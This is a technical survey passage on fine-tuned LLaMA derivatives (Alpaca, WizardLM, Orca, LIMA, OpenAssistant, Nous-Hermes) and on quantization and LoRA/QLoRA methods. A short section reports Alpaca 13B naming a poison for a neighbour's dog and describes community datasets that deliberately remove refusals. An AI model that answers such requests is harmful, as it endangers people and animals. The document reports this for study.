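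In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Koala's developers (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at what such training transfers. They trained LLaMA 7B and 13B, and the older GPT-2, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. In one test, they asked ChatGPT and their best imitation model how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training a program by trial and error. Both replied with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, and a reader who didn't know the subject could easily have preferred either answer. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation's was completely wrong. It claimed, for example, that REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic.

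Training on more of these conversations did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval or NaturalQuestions, and sometimes lowered them. Starting from a larger base model did raise scores. When the researchers trained LLaMA on about 6,000 synthetic questions modelled on NaturalQuestions, its score on that benchmark also rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. Some of the gain may again have come from learning the expected answer format, but the experiment shows that a small dataset can greatly improve a model's score on a test it closely resembles. General chat data, by contrast, mainly changes how the model answers. The study tested no models larger than 13B, so it does not show how well the method works with larger versions of LLaMA.

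### Lost skills

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do. In a later paper, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023), in *GPT4All*, published scores for many models on seven tests of reading, common sense and school science. These are the results for three 13B models, in percent:

| Test | LLaMA | Vicuna | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 68.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 |
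| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 42.2 | 43.6 | 42.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 79.1 | 76.8 | 77.9 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 76.2 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| WinoGrande (what a word in a sentence refers to) | 70.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 60.0 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 44.6 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Average | 63.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |

Vicuna's average is almost the same as LLaMA's, but only because of BoolQ. On the other six tests, its average fell from 62.0 to 60.1. Some of the individual drops could be due to chance. A two-point difference on ARC-challenge means little because the test has only about 1,200 questions, but the three-point drop on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000, is probably real.

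The lower scores don't prove that the models lost knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues blamed the mismatch between conversational training data and the style of the tests, and training on conversations may make a model worse at picking the next line of a passage. Fine-tuning also didn't always lower scores. Alpaca 7B, which had trained on far less text than Vicuna and on shorter answers, did better than LLaMA 7B on five of the seven tests, raising the average from 61.0 to 62.5. GPT4All 7B, despite its much larger dataset, averaged 60.3, slightly below the base model.

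### Refusals and the end of the Alpaca demo

A tuned model also learns to refuse some requests if its training data contains refusals by its teacher. Xu and colleagues asked several models which poison to use on a neighbour's dog. Alpaca 13B named one, while Baize refused. Baize had been trained on ChatGPT's dialogues, and its standard prompt also told it to decline unethical requests. Xu's team warned that users could remove some of this protection by changing the prompt. Nomic AI, by contrast, had deleted examples in which GPT-3.5-Turbo refused to answer from GPT4All's training data.

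The Stanford team did not consider Alpaca safe enough for general use. The public demo used a filter based on OpenAI's moderation service and added a hidden statistical pattern to Alpaca's text so that others could identify it. On 21 March, eight days after the announcement, the team shut the demo down because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

The data and code stayed online. Taori and colleagues had argued that publishing them added little risk once the recipe was known, because the recipe was so simple. According to The Stanford Daily, more than 2,400 users had copied the code by 2 April. Eric Wang, a former Stanford student, had already used the recipe to build Alpaca-LoRA, which had its own public demo.

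## How later fine-tunes improved the training data

Alpaca's procedure was cheap to repeat, but it produced mostly easy requests and short answers, so other developers tried to improve the examples. They made the requests harder, had the teacher model explain its answers, carefully chose a few examples, asked people to write the answers, or combined datasets that others had published. Each approach led to at least one well-known derivative.

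| Model | Published | Base model | Training data | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | LLaMA 30B, among others | 10,968 complete conversation trees, sometimes with other data | Volunteers |
| WizardLM | April 2023 | LLaMA 7B | 70,000 requests | ChatGPT |
| LIMA | May 2023 | LLaMA 65B | 1,000 examples | Forum users and the researchers |
| Orca | June 2023 | LLaMA 13B | 6 million answers | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 |
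| Nous-Hermes | Mid-2023 | LLaMA 13B | Over 300,000 examples | Mostly GPT-4 |

### Harder requests

People who write requests for a dataset tend to write easy ones, since hard ones take expertise and effort. *WizardLM* (2023), a paper from Microsoft and Peking University, used ChatGPT to write the requests instead. Its method, Evol-Instruct, starts with Alpaca's requests and rewrites them over four rounds. In each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random for each request. Five of the prompts tell ChatGPT to make the request harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding input such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new and rarer request from the same field.

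In an invented example, the original request is "What is 15% of 80?" Adding a constraint might turn it into "What is 15% of 80, and how can I work it out without a calculator?" A second rewrite, for more reasoning steps, might produce "An $80 jacket is reduced by 15%, and then by a further 10% of the new price. What does it cost now, and how can I work that out without a calculator?" Each rewrite adds 10 to 20 words, the most the prompts allow. The researchers wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they thought too many extremely complex requests would make the model worse at other tasks.

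ChatGPT then answers the new request, and a filter discards the rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges the new request equivalent to the old one.
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The request has copied a phrase such as "rewritten prompt" from the instructions.

None of these rules checks whether the answer is right. The jacket costs $61.20, but if ChatGPT had added the two discounts together and answered $60, the example would have stayed in the dataset. ChatGPT has more chances to make such mistakes on harder requests. The "sorry" rule was meant to remove requests that were too difficult for ChatGPT, but it must also have removed some short refusals of harmful requests.

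The four rounds took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 requests. The team trained LLaMA 7B on a sample of 70,000 to match the size of Vicuna's dataset. Training took 70 hours on eight V100s. They also replaced the answers in Alpaca's data with ChatGPT's, so that their comparison with Alpaca mostly measured the effect of the requests.

Ten annotators ranked the models' answers to 218 new test requests. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna 7B's, but only 3.8 points higher on the 80 questions that Vicuna's developers had used. The WizardLM team had built the larger test to include more hard requests, the kind its method was designed for. WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall (28.0% wins to 40.8%) but beat it on the hardest requests (42.9% to 35.0%).

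That last result is doubtful, because GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT when it judged the same hard requests. The researchers attributed the disagreement partly to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting. GPT-4 rated WizardLM at 78% of ChatGPT's level on average and found it clearly weaker in code, mathematics and reasoning. Evol-Instruct is cheap and needs almost no human labour, but it seems to have improved WizardLM's handling of complicated instructions more than its ability to solve hard problems.

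### Explanations instead of bare answers

If the teacher answers a multiple-choice question with just "B", the example leaves out the steps for reaching that answer, which an explanation would supply. Writing out the steps also helps the finished model reach an answer, but only if the steps come first, because an explanation given afterward can't change the answer.

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft applied this idea on a large scale in *Orca* (2023). They took several million tasks from FLAN, Google's collection of language exercises, and began each with one of 16 system prompts, which are general instructions about how a chatbot should behave. Some prompts told the teacher to think step by step and justify each step, and another told it to explain as if to a five-year-old.

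ChatGPT answered five million of the tasks, and GPT-4 answered one million. The team trained LLaMA 13B on ChatGPT's answers first and then on GPT-4's. ChatGPT was cheaper and faster, and its simpler explanations were supposed to prepare the small model for GPT-4's. The order seems to have helped, or at least the extra data did. A version trained only on GPT-4's answers scored 37.2 on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, while the full version scored 41.7. The other main test was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that earlier language models had found difficult. All these scores are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no solved examples:

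| Benchmark | Vicuna 13B | Orca 13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, but Vicuna is a poor baseline for measuring the gain. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta later reported that the untuned LLaMA 13B scored 37.0 on BIG-Bench Hard and 33.9 on AGIEval with at least three solved examples in the prompt. Orca beat those scores by about 13 and 8 points, compared with 26 and 12 points over Vicuna. The smaller figures are rough because the two teams did not use identical questions, but the base model could probably already achieve much of Orca's improvement over Vicuna.

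It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed, because Orca was trained on about 85 times as many examples as Vicuna, and many FLAN tasks resemble test questions. Gudibande and colleagues had shown that training on examples similar to the test questions can by itself raise scores.

The method took a lot of time and compute for a fine-tune. Collecting the answers took weeks, and training took 200 hours on 20 A100s. Those 4,000 GPU-hours are about 21 times what Vicuna needed, but only 3% of what Meta had used to train LLaMA 13B.

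### A thousand chosen examples

*LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", appeared two weeks before Orca. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its users want. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65B model on exactly 1,000 requests and answers, one six-thousandth as many examples as Orca used. Most of the team worked at Meta and did not need the leaked files. The researchers took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, choosing highly rated answers of moderate length that were not in the first person. Another 200 came from wikiHow, 150 were stories and poems from Reddit, and 50 came from a research collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in a uniform tone.

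The dataset has about 750,000 tokens. Training on it for fifteen passes would take about eight GPU-hours at the speed of Meta's original training. Memory is the harder requirement. At 16 bytes per weight, fine-tuning the 65B model takes more than 1,000 GB of memory, or at least 14 A100s. Few hobbyists had that many.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which had generated Alpaca's training data. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also tended to beat a 65B model that the team had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. This comparison is the most informative because both models had the same base, although the Alpaca model's short answers may have put it at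 a disadvantage.

Zhou and colleagues explained the results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The best evidence came from conversation. LIMA was first tuned only on single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed on one of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it needed to hold a conversation.

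In a further experiment with LLaMA 7B, the team had ChatGPT grade answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference. But an improvement in, say, algebra might easily not show up in a general helpfulness grade.

The preference results have a similar weakness. Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers had trouble noticing clear differences between imitation models and ChatGPT. The LIMA researchers also wrote most of their own test requests. Different people wrote the training and test requests, but LIMA acknowledges that the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

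The method's main drawback is that it needs skilled labour. Zhou and colleagues wrote that creating the examples took significant mental effort and was hard to scale up. They also wrote that an unlucky choice of tokens or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. A small dataset also leaves gaps, and only 13 of the examples showed how to fully or partly decline a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

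### Answers written by volunteers

OpenAssistant was an attempt to collect much more human-written data without depending on a company's model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages on a website. One volunteer wrote an opening request, others wrote competing replies, and others ranked those replies or continued the conversation from them, producing a tree of possible conversations.

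The project collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and people submitted all but 8,576 of them. Most of the 66,497 conversation trees contained only the opening request, while the 10,968 complete ones contained 92,365 messages. The team released everything under a licence that allowed commercial use, so developers could use the data with any base model.

A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages, so their interests and opinions are overrepresented. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were male, and the median age was 26. Some contributors pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organizers banned those they caught and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged they could not find every case.

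The fine-tuned 30B LLaMA model averaged 68.0 on the seven tests that Nomic AI also used, slightly above the untuned 65B model's 67.2. It solved 20% of HumanEval's coding problems, compared with 72% for ChatGPT. Meta had measured 21.7% for the base 30B model, so the tuning apparently had not improved its coding.

The model's scores also can't be attributed entirely to human writing. Kilcher and colleagues mixed other datasets into the training data for some of their models. For one built on Falcon, a base model from Abu Dhabi, the additions included 16,963 conversations from Vicuna's data, which ChatGPT had helped to write. They gave no such list for the LLaMA models.

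The rankings also allowed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. Other language models rated the 30B model higher after this training, but its HumanEval score fell from 20% to 15%. The team suspected that the results were mixed partly because its volunteers had ranked answers written by people. OpenAI had used rankings of its own model's answers, which show more directly what to change in that model.

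### Mixed datasets and missing refusals

By mid-2023, hobbyists could build a large dataset mostly from other people's work. Nous Research's *Model Card* for Nous-Hermes 13B lists about a dozen sources, including WizardLM's rewritten requests, collections of code and role-play, and science questions. Training on the mixture took more than 50 hours on eight A100s.

Mixing is quick and covers many skills, and Nous-Hermes did well on the seven tests. Its average, calculated from its model card, is 68.8 with scores adjusted for answer length and 65.0 without, compared with the 63.0 that Anand and colleagues reported for LLaMA 13B. The adjusted average is probably the right one to compare, since the unadjusted HellaSwag score (61.4) is far below anything in their table, but different people ran the tests. Nous Research wrote that the model "rivals GPT-3.5-turbo", but the card gives no scores for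 GPT-3.5-turbo.

Training a model on a mixture of datasets makes it hard to tell which ones helped. The developer would have to train more versions, each leaving out one dataset, to learn whether the science questions improved the model or the role-play made it worse. Mixing also spreads errors, because a wrong answer in WizardLM's data can end up in every mixture that includes it.

Some of the training data came from jondurbin's *airoboros*, a program that generates it. The program follows Self-Instruct but needs no hand-written tasks. It supplies random topics to vary the requests and compares each new request with the existing ones to avoid near-copies. Separate parts of the program produce data for particular skills. The 13B model described in jondurbin's *airoboros 13b gpt4 1.1* specialized in answering from a supplied text, even when the text contradicted what LLaMA had learned. Given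 a text saying that blueberries had turned green, it answered that they were green. This is useful for questions about a company's documents, but it also makes the model repeat any mistakes in them.

The same card lists mathematics and reasoning among the skills the data targeted, and adds "although it still sucks". On 20 June, about two weeks after Orca's publication, jondurbin uploaded *airoboros-65b-gpt4-1.3*, whose data included thousands of "orca style" examples that gave the reasoning before the answer. The developer warned users that this version "has problems" and that they might prefer to wait for the next one.

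Many community datasets left out refusals, as GPT4All's had. The card for *OpenHermes-13B*, a later model trained on the public part of the Nous-Hermes data, says that the filtering removed OpenAI's refusals, disclaimers and sentences beginning "As an AI". One reason to do this is that ChatGPT sometimes refused harmless requests. Another is that a model trained on its disclaimers may repeat them where they make no sense. But the filtering also removes justified refusals, so a model tuned on the remaining data will usually try to answer whatever it is asked. Filtering adds no knowledge, so how much harm the answers could do still depends mostly on what the base model had learned and what else is in the data.

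### What later research kept and revised

The idea that tuning mainly changes style has held up fairly well for ordinary conversation. Researchers have tested it by giving a base model and its tuned version the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarizes this work and concludes that much of the difference lies in a narrow group of stylistic tokens, and that careful data selection or even a short prompt can produce similar changes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, still teaches LIMA's lesson that a few varied, well-chosen examples can be better than a large, repetitive set.

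The hypothesis needed revision for mathematics and reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared versions of Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with versions fine-tuned on 1,000 task-specific examples. The task-specific versions did far better on GSM8K's word problems and on questions that require combining several facts. A thousand examples can therefore improve a model a great deal, but how much depends on whether they suit the task. A developer who tests only a general chat version of a model, as Meta did with LLaMA-I, can badly underestimate how well the model will perform once someone else fine-tunes it for a particular task.

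Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues took this further in *s1* (2025), fine-tuning a 32B model from Alibaba on 1,000 difficult questions with long worked solutions from one of Google's models. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53%, or one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the same pool gave only 37%, which supports LIMA's emphasis on selection. However, Alibaba had already trained its model heavily on mathematics, so it had much more mathematical ability for a thousand examples to bring out than LLaMA 1 did.

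LIMA found that extra examples make no difference, but this has not held for reasoning in general. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues trained a 7B model on worked solutions in mathematics, code and science, and its results kept improving as they increased the dataset to 1.2 million examples. This approach is closer to Orca's than to LIMA's. Small models in particular still seem to benefit from many explanations, if the teacher's solutions are good.

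## How LLaMA was made to run and train on cheap hardware

The Alpaca and Vicuna teams each used eight A100 processors, and few individuals owned even one. Within three months of the leak, a person with a single gaming card could run and fine-tune the 33B model, and a laptop without a suitable graphics card could run the 7B model. Programmers did this by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) and by training a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights.

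### The memory LLaMA needs

Meta distributed each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. Storing the weights at 4 bits each takes a quarter of the space. The table's figures are calculated from the parameter counts.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Full fine-tuning at 12 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13 GB | 3.4 GB | 80 GB |
| 13B | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 156 GB |
| 33B | 65 GB | 16 GB | 390 GB |
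| 65B | 130 GB | 33 GB | 782 GB |

Actual file sizes are close to those in the table. The notes to a compression program, *GPTQ for LLaMa CUDA*, list the 65B model at 121.0 GB before compression and 31.1 GB after, apparently in the gigabytes that computers often report, which are about 7% larger than those in the table. A gaming card with 24 GB could therefore hold the 7B model at 16 bits or the 33B model at 4 bits.

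Training needs several times more memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts ordinary fine-tuning of the 65B model at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per weight. A typical program uses two bytes for the weight itself and two for its gradient, the number used to decide which way to adjust the weight and how strongly. It uses another eight for two running averages of past gradients, which help it choose the size of each adjustment. Many programs also keep a more precise four-byte copy of every weight, which brings the total to the 16 bytes assumed earlier for Alpaca and LIMA.

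### Quantizing four numbers by hand

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program has to replace each weight with a nearby value from a short list. In the simplest method, it divides the weights into blocks and finds the largest weight in each block, ignoring signs. It divides that number by 7 to get the block's scale, s. Then it divides every weight w in the block by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number:

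s = max|w| / 7  q = round(w / s)  restored weight = s × q

The file stores each weight as a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits in 4 bits, along with one scale per block of weights. To use the weights, the program multiplies each number by its block's scale.

Take a block of four weights whose largest is −0.70. The scale is 0.70 / 7, or 0.10:

| Weight | Divided by the scale | Stored | Restored | Error |
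|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.04 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |

No error can exceed half the scale. But if the last weight had been −7.00, the scale would have been 1.0, and the other three weights would all have become zero. One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block inaccurate. Smaller blocks limit this problem to fewer weights, but they need more scales. With one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights, the scales add half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" storage takes 4.5 bits per weight.

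### What GPTQ does better

Plain rounding treats each weight separately, but a layer's output depends on many weights acting together. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), published four months before Meta announced LLaMA, introduced a method that aims to preserve this output. The method runs a small sample of text through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. For the layer's weight matrix W, it then looks for a quantized matrix Ŵ that keeps the squared difference between WX and ŴX small.

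GPTQ works through the matrix one column at a time. After rounding a column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the new error as possible. Suppose two weights, 0.34 and 0.23, always receive the same input, so only their sum of 0.57 matters. With a scale of 0.10, plain rounding gives 0.3 and 0.2, a sum of 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.27 and rounds to 0.3. The sum is now 0.6, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.07. Real inputs are only partly alike, so GPTQ uses the sample to calculate how much of each error to pass on. The method needs no retraining, and Frantar and colleagues quantized models of 175 billion parameters in about four GPU-hours.

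The GPTQ paper tested its method on other models, so the measurements of its accuracy on LLaMA come from later work. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5.68 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.68 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table combines results on Wikipedia text from two papers. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) tested GPTQ without small blocks, and *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used blocks of 128 weights. All the quantized versions use 4 bits.

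| Model | 16 bits | Rounding | GPTQ | Rounding, blocks of 128 | GPTQ, blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.68 | 6.43 | 6.13 | 5.96 | 5.83 |
| 13B | 5.09 | 5.55 | 5.40 | 5.25 | 5.20 |
| 33B | 4.10 | 4.57 | 4.48 | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| 65B | 3.53 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.66 |

At 4 bits without small blocks, rounding raised the 7B model's perplexity by 13% and GPTQ raised it by 8%. With blocks of 128, GPTQ raised it by less than 3%, but for models of 13B and larger, it was hardly better than rounding. So at 4 bits, small blocks helped more than GPTQ did. GPTQ was more useful at 3 bits, where rounding raised the 65B model's perplexity to 10.59 and GPTQ kept it at 5.04, according to *GPTQ for LLaMa CUDA*.

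The first attempts were less successful. *GPTQ-for-LLaMa*, a program that applied GPTQ to Meta's files, was online by 11 March, eight days after the leak. At first, its 7B model scored worse with GPTQ (6.79) than with plain rounding (6.28). The developer then improved the GPTQ score to 6.16 by dividing the weights into blocks of 64. Processing the columns in a different order later helped too. Lin and colleagues used that reordering for the GPTQ results in the table, and without it their 7B model scored 6.22.

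The table also shows why people with limited memory chose a larger model at lower precision. The 13B model at 4 bits has a lower perplexity than the 7B at 16 bits and takes half the space. The same is true of the 65B model at 4 bits compared with the 33B at 16 bits.

A small rise in perplexity can come with a larger loss of accuracy on tasks with many steps, because one wrong token early in a calculation can ruin the rest. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B on the math word problems in GSM8K. The model solved 26.2% of them at 16 bits, 24.3% after GPTQ and 21.2% after plain rounding, which is nearly a fifth fewer than at 16 bits. LLaMA 1 might have lost more or less, but anyone who claims that 4-bit weights barely reduce performance should name the test they used.

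Other methods soon reduced the accuracy lost to rounding even further. *SpQR* kept the most sensitive weights, under 1% of the total, at 16 bits and stored the rest at 3 or 4. At an average of about 4.7 bits per weight, all four LLaMA models came within roughly 1% of their original perplexity. Lin and colleagues instead found the weights that handled the largest inputs and rescaled them before rounding, which reduced their errors without mixing formats.

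### llama.cpp and the laptop

On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA in plain C and C++ without other software libraries. At first it used only a computer's ordinary processor. He had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Using 4-bit weights, llama.cpp reduced the 7B model to a file of about 4 GB, somewhat more than the 3.4 GB in the table, largely because the file also stores the scales. Willison wrote on 13 March that 4 GB of memory was apparently enough to get some output. People had already run the model on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, though he wrote that it ran "glacially slowly".

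Memory speed explains most of the difference in how fast devices generate text. To write one token, the computer has to read nearly every weight once, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. The maximum number of tokens per second is therefore roughly the memory's read speed divided by the model's size. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it should need at least 13 milliseconds per token for a 7B model at 16 bits. Lin and colleagues measured 310 milliseconds for 20 tokens, or 15.5 milliseconds per token.

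By the same calculation, a laptop that reads 100 GB per second from memory could generate at most 7 tokens per second with the 16-bit 7B model and 25 with the 4 GB file. A small board that reads 4 GB per second could generate at most one token per second with the same file. If the board's memory can't hold the whole file, it must reread part of the model from a much slower storage card for every token.

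Quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller. Lin and colleagues used their own software to run Llama 2 13B, which is the same size as LLaMA 13B, on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card. It generated about 30 tokens per second, faster than most people read. The *SpQR* team ran LLaMA 65B on a single 80 GB A100, which could not hold the model at 16 bits, and got 11 tokens per second after a long prompt.

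When llama.cpp came out, it was unclear how much 4-bit quantization reduced quality, and Willison noted that he had not seen a robust comparison between the 4-bit and 16-bit files. In *A direct comparison between llama.cpp, AutoGPTQ, ExLlama, and transformers perplexities*, oobabooga later tested the files people were downloading. An improved 4-bit format for llama.cpp gave LLaMA 7B a perplexity of 6.26, and a recent GPTQ file with blocks of 128 gave 6.29, so users had little reason to choose between them on quality. An older GPTQ file with the same block size scored a worse 6.54, so two 4-bit LLaMA 7B files made with the same method could differ more than files made with different methods.

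### LoRA: training two thin matrices

Quantization let LLaMA run on cheaper hardware, but ordinary fine-tuning still needed 80 GB or more of memory, even for the smallest model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that memory use by freezing the original weights and training a correction to add to them. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Nomic AI used it for GPT4All.

Many of the matrices in LLaMA 7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each contains 16,777,216 weights. A full correction would need just as many numbers. LoRA builds it by multiplying a tall, thin matrix B by a short, wide matrix A:

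W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix, r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed number that controls the strength of the correction. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original.

In a smaller example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by the row (3, 5) fills a whole matrix, with 3 and 5 in the first row and 6 and 10 in the second. Adding this correction changes every entry of the original matrix, but the correction's second row must always be twice its first. At rank 8, each of the correction's 4,096 rows is a mixture of the same eight patterns, which allows more variety but still not every possible matrix. LoRA relies on the change needed for a new task being simple enough to fit this form. That is plausible for teaching a base model to answer requests, which mostly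 draws on abilities it already has.

Training takes less memory because the frozen weights need no stored gradients or running averages. The weights themselves must still be in memory, because the program runs the text through them and then works backwards through them to calculate how to change A and B. After training, the developer can add the correction to the original weights, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. A developer can also store many such corrections, called adapters, for different tasks and keep only one copy of the base model (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*).

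In March 2023, Eric Wang's Alpaca-LoRA used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B on Stanford's Alpaca data. Because the base model is frozen, its 13 GB of weights leave room on a 24 GB gaming card for everything else training requires. Developers at the time usually adapted only two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, both in the attention part, which relates each token to the ones before it. At rank 8, this means training 4.2 million numbers, 0.06% of the model, and produces an adapter file of about 8 MB.

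When Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data, they matched full fine-tuning only when they put adapters on all the large matrices in every layer, rather than just the usual query and value attention matrices. The adapters' rank made no difference. Alpaca-LoRA, which adapted only attention matrices, therefore probably lost a little quality, which its users could have recovered by adapting the other large matrices too, using very little extra memory.

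### QLoRA and Guanaco

For the 65B model, LoRA alone did not save enough memory, since the frozen weights still took 130 GB. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues stored those weights at 4 bits and kept only the trainable adapters at 16. To multiply by a frozen matrix, the program converts its weights back to 16 bits, then discards the converted copy afterward. The team also made three additions to make better use of a single card's memory.

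NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, replaces the evenly spaced values of the hand example. A trained model's weights mostly follow a bell curve centered near zero, so few of them use the outermost of the evenly spaced values. NF4's 16 values are close together near zero (0, 0.080, 0.161) and far apart at the extremes (0.563, 0.723, 1), so that each should represent about the same number of weights. Dividing the four weights above by 0.70, rounding to the nearest NF4 values and multiplying by 0.70 again gives 0.394, −0.129, 0.237 and −0.70. The errors add up to 0.05, down from 0.09. Across several families of models, including LLaMA, the average perplexity was 27.4 with NF4 and 34.3 with ordinary 4-bit integers.

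QLoRA quantizes weights in blocks of 64. A 32-bit scale for each block would add 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization compresses these scales to 8 bits, in blocks of 256, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on the 65B model.

Paged optimizers handle brief peaks in memory use, which occur when a batch contains long examples. The program moves the optimizer's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory and fetches them when they are next needed, instead of stopping with an error. The 33B model does not quite fit on a 24 GB card without this.

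Together these methods reduced the memory for fine-tuning the 65B model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional GPU. To check quality, the team fine-tuned all four LLaMA sizes on two datasets with 16-bit and 4-bit base weights. The average MMLU score was 53.0 with 16-bit weights, 53.1 with NF4, and 52.2 with an older 4-bit format. Individual NF4 results differed from the 16-bit results by up to 1.4 points in either direction, which looks like chance.

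But both sides of that comparison used LoRA. The team compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on smaller models, and acknowledged that they had not shown it could match full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B because the experiment would have cost too much. The paper's claim that QLoRA preserves full 16-bit performance is therefore well supported for small models but is an extrapolation for the largest.

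The team used QLoRA to build Guanaco, a family of chatbots in all four LLaMA sizes. The training data came from conversations by OpenAssistant's volunteers, with only the top-ranked reply kept at each point, which left 9,209 examples. The team trained on the user's messages as well as the replies and used no reinforcement learning. Each model took 1,875 steps of 16 examples, or a little over three passes through the data. The 65B version took 24 hours on one professional card, and the 33B took less than 12 on a consumer card. Even at an A100's price of $2 an hour, the 65B run would have cost under $50. GPT-4 scored Guanaco 65B at 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's 80 questions.

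### Cheaper access to the same abilities

None of this made LLaMA know more. On MMLU, Guanaco did slightly better than its base at 7B and slightly worse at the other sizes. Tuning on FLAN v2, an enlarged version of the collection behind Orca, helped much more, but mainly in the smaller models:

| MMLU, five-shot | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | 35.1 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
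| Guanaco | 36.6 | 46.4 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA tuned on FLAN v2 with QLoRA | 44.5 | 51.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

FLAN v2 resembles MMLU, so its gains come from the choice of data. Any other way of training on the same examples should have produced similar gains, and 16-bit LoRA did. The best 65B result in the table is five points below the 68.9 that Meta reported for its own instruction-tuned model, LLaMA-I. Quantization can't explain the gap, because the 16-bit version tuned on FLAN v2 scored 62.5. The team trained its 65B model on just 160,000 examples, and longer training might have helped.

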